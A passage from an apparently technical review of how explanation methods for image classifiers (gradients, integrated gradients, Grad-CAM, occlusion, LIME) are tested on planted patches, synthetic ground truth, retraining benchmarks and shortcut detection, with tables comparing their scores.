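In *BEAM*, Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) extend the approach to vision transformers. They again report that some methods mark every copy of a pattern and fail to explain the absence of a feature. They also find that methods explain non-linear relationships incorrectly, and that accuracy differs between pixels that support a class and pixels that count against it. A patch test reveals little about any of these problems, because it usually checks only whether the map marks one added region.

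### How far the rankings agree

The table compares four common methods across these tests. The second column repeats results from earlier sections.

| Method | Planted patches and triggers | SMERF, one relevant object | Disconnected photographs | Hand-built network, energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Near chance on ResNet patches, slightly better than an edge detector on triggers | Below 0.5 | Almost perfect | 0.54 |
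| Integrated gradients | No better than an edge detector on triggers | Above 0.5 | Almost perfect | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 76% of the score on VGG19 patches | Above 0.5 | Marks the wrong photograph | 0.05 |
| Occlusion | The only tool that consistently beat an edge detector on triggers | Not tested | Good | 0.15 |

No method does well in every column. The tests use different networks, scores and settings, so a method's low figure in one column doesn't necessarily contradict its high figure in another. But a method chosen from one column could easily be a poor choice for the task in another.

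Even within a single study, the ranking can depend on the score and the type of data. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) started from computer-drawn birds whose parts determine their class. They removed one part at a time, such as the beak or the wings, and took the change in the network's output as that part's correct importance.

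On silhouettes of the birds, integrated gradients scored 0.38 for similarity to the correct map, and LIME came last with 0.29. LIME came first on a version of the area under the ROC curve, with 0.93, while integrated gradients scored 0.51, close to chance. RISE did best when the researchers turned the outlines into time series.

On tables of numbers, plain gradients had a similarity of 0.98 and LIME again came last. The test almost guaranteed the gradients' high score, because its answer key records how the output changes when one number falls by a hundredth of its range, which is very nearly the definition of a gradient. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues regard synthetic tests as a complement to evaluation in real applications, not a replacement for it.

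*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) found the same instability on a larger scale. Rankings differed strongly between datasets, models and evaluation procedures, but were very consistent between snapshots of the same network taken during training. A ranking from one patch experiment may therefore hold for a later version of that network but not for a different architecture.

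### Testing natural features without an answer key

Some researchers test explanations on ordinary photographs by measuring how useful the marked pixels are. The best-known test, ROAR, removes the highest-scored pixels from the whole dataset, trains a new network on what remains, and measures its accuracy. If the explanations are good, accuracy should fall sharply. Many popular methods did no better than random maps on this test.

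Cai, Ardoin and colleagues attribute part of this to the test itself in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026). Removing the highest-scoring pixels first leaves the strongly negative ones in place. These often lie on the object, because a feature shared by two classes can support one more than the other. The new network learns to use them, so its accuracy stays high even if the explanation was correct.

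Their alternative keeps the highest-scored pixels and removes the rest. It then retrains only the last part of the original network, using a tenth of the training images. A second run removes the pixels with the largest absolute scores first. The gap between the two accuracy curves measures the explanation's quality, and a random map would produce a gap of about zero.

| Method | Small network, handwritten digits | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Swin transformer, ImageNet |
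|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 26.0 | −1.4 | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 39.5 | 5.2 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.5 | 20.0 | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | not tested | not tested | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Integrated gradients did much better than plain gradients on the convolutional networks, but was close to random on the Swin transformer. Cai and colleagues suggest that the gradient may be saturated along most of the path from the baseline, or that interacting features may cancel out. They illustrate the second possibility with f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)². Both inputs rise together from 0 to 1 along the path, so the gradient is always zero and both inputs get a score of zero, even though changing either one alone would change the output.

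The test works on natural features without a planted cause, but it measures whether pixels help a retrained classifier recognise a class, which they can do without having caused the original network's prediction. The shape of the remaining area may also reveal the class, even if the pixels inside it contain little information. The test fills removed pixels with the baseline value that integrated gradients uses, which may favour that method. The comparison leaves out Grad-CAM, occlusion and LIME, so it doesn't show whether their results on patches carry over to natural features.

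### Shortcuts that look less like patches

A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on the tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They planted all three, but the blur is closer to a natural shortcut because it is neither compact nor conspicuous.

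Heat maps could reveal the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for, but all the methods did poorly on the blur. This is some of the clearest evidence that success on a patch-like cause doesn't carry over to other causes, because the researchers tested both kinds with the same explanation methods and datasets.

A tester who plants a patch knows to explain images that contain it, but someone looking for an unknown shortcut may inspect only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues tested this situation by comparing explanation maps from networks that relied on a spurious signal with maps from normal networks, using images without the signal. They concluded that users could not reliably tell from the maps that anything was wrong.

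They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, others saw different kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only predictions. Among people who had not been told about possible shortcuts, the median for the spurious network was 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 without an explanation. The maps may have made people more cautious, but people did not reject the network. Among those who had been told, the medians were again 3 and 4, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only an explanation based on named concepts, which can test directly for a suspected shortcut, lowered that group's median to 2.

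*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. Both positions could be right if the maps contain useful information that people don't notice.

Natural images also contain correlations that a pasted patch lacks. *EXACT* (2024) discusses suppressor variables, which are pixels that carry no information about the class on their own but correlate with pixels that do. *XAI-TRIS* gives the example of background areas that capture the general lighting. A network could use them to correct for a dark photograph and so identify the object more accurately. Benchmarks count marking such pixels as an error, but if the network uses them, the map is correct about the network. A patch's content seldom correlates with the photograph around it in this way, so patch tests rarely raise this problem.

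### The missing comparison

No published study appears to score the same explanation methods on both planted and natural causes and compare the results. The nearest is by Zhang and colleagues, who built a network by hand to count coloured pixels. They ranked methods by how well their maps matched the known answer, then by each of three common tests that change pixels and measure how the output changes. The rank correlations between the first ranking and the other three, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, were 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81. When they altered the network to respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might, the correlations fell to 0.02, 0.47 and 0.65. All the images were synthetic, so the study compares ways of scoring methods but doesn't test whether scores on planted causes predict scores on natural ones.

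A direct study would need natural causes with measured effects. Researchers could take photographs of cows, replace the grass with sand, and keep the images in which this changes the prediction. They could then attack the same network with patches and compare how the explanation methods rank on the two sets. The edits would have to stay within the intended area, but image generators sometimes change other parts of the image. The study would also need many methods or many networks, because with only ten methods a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be unlikely to be due to chance.
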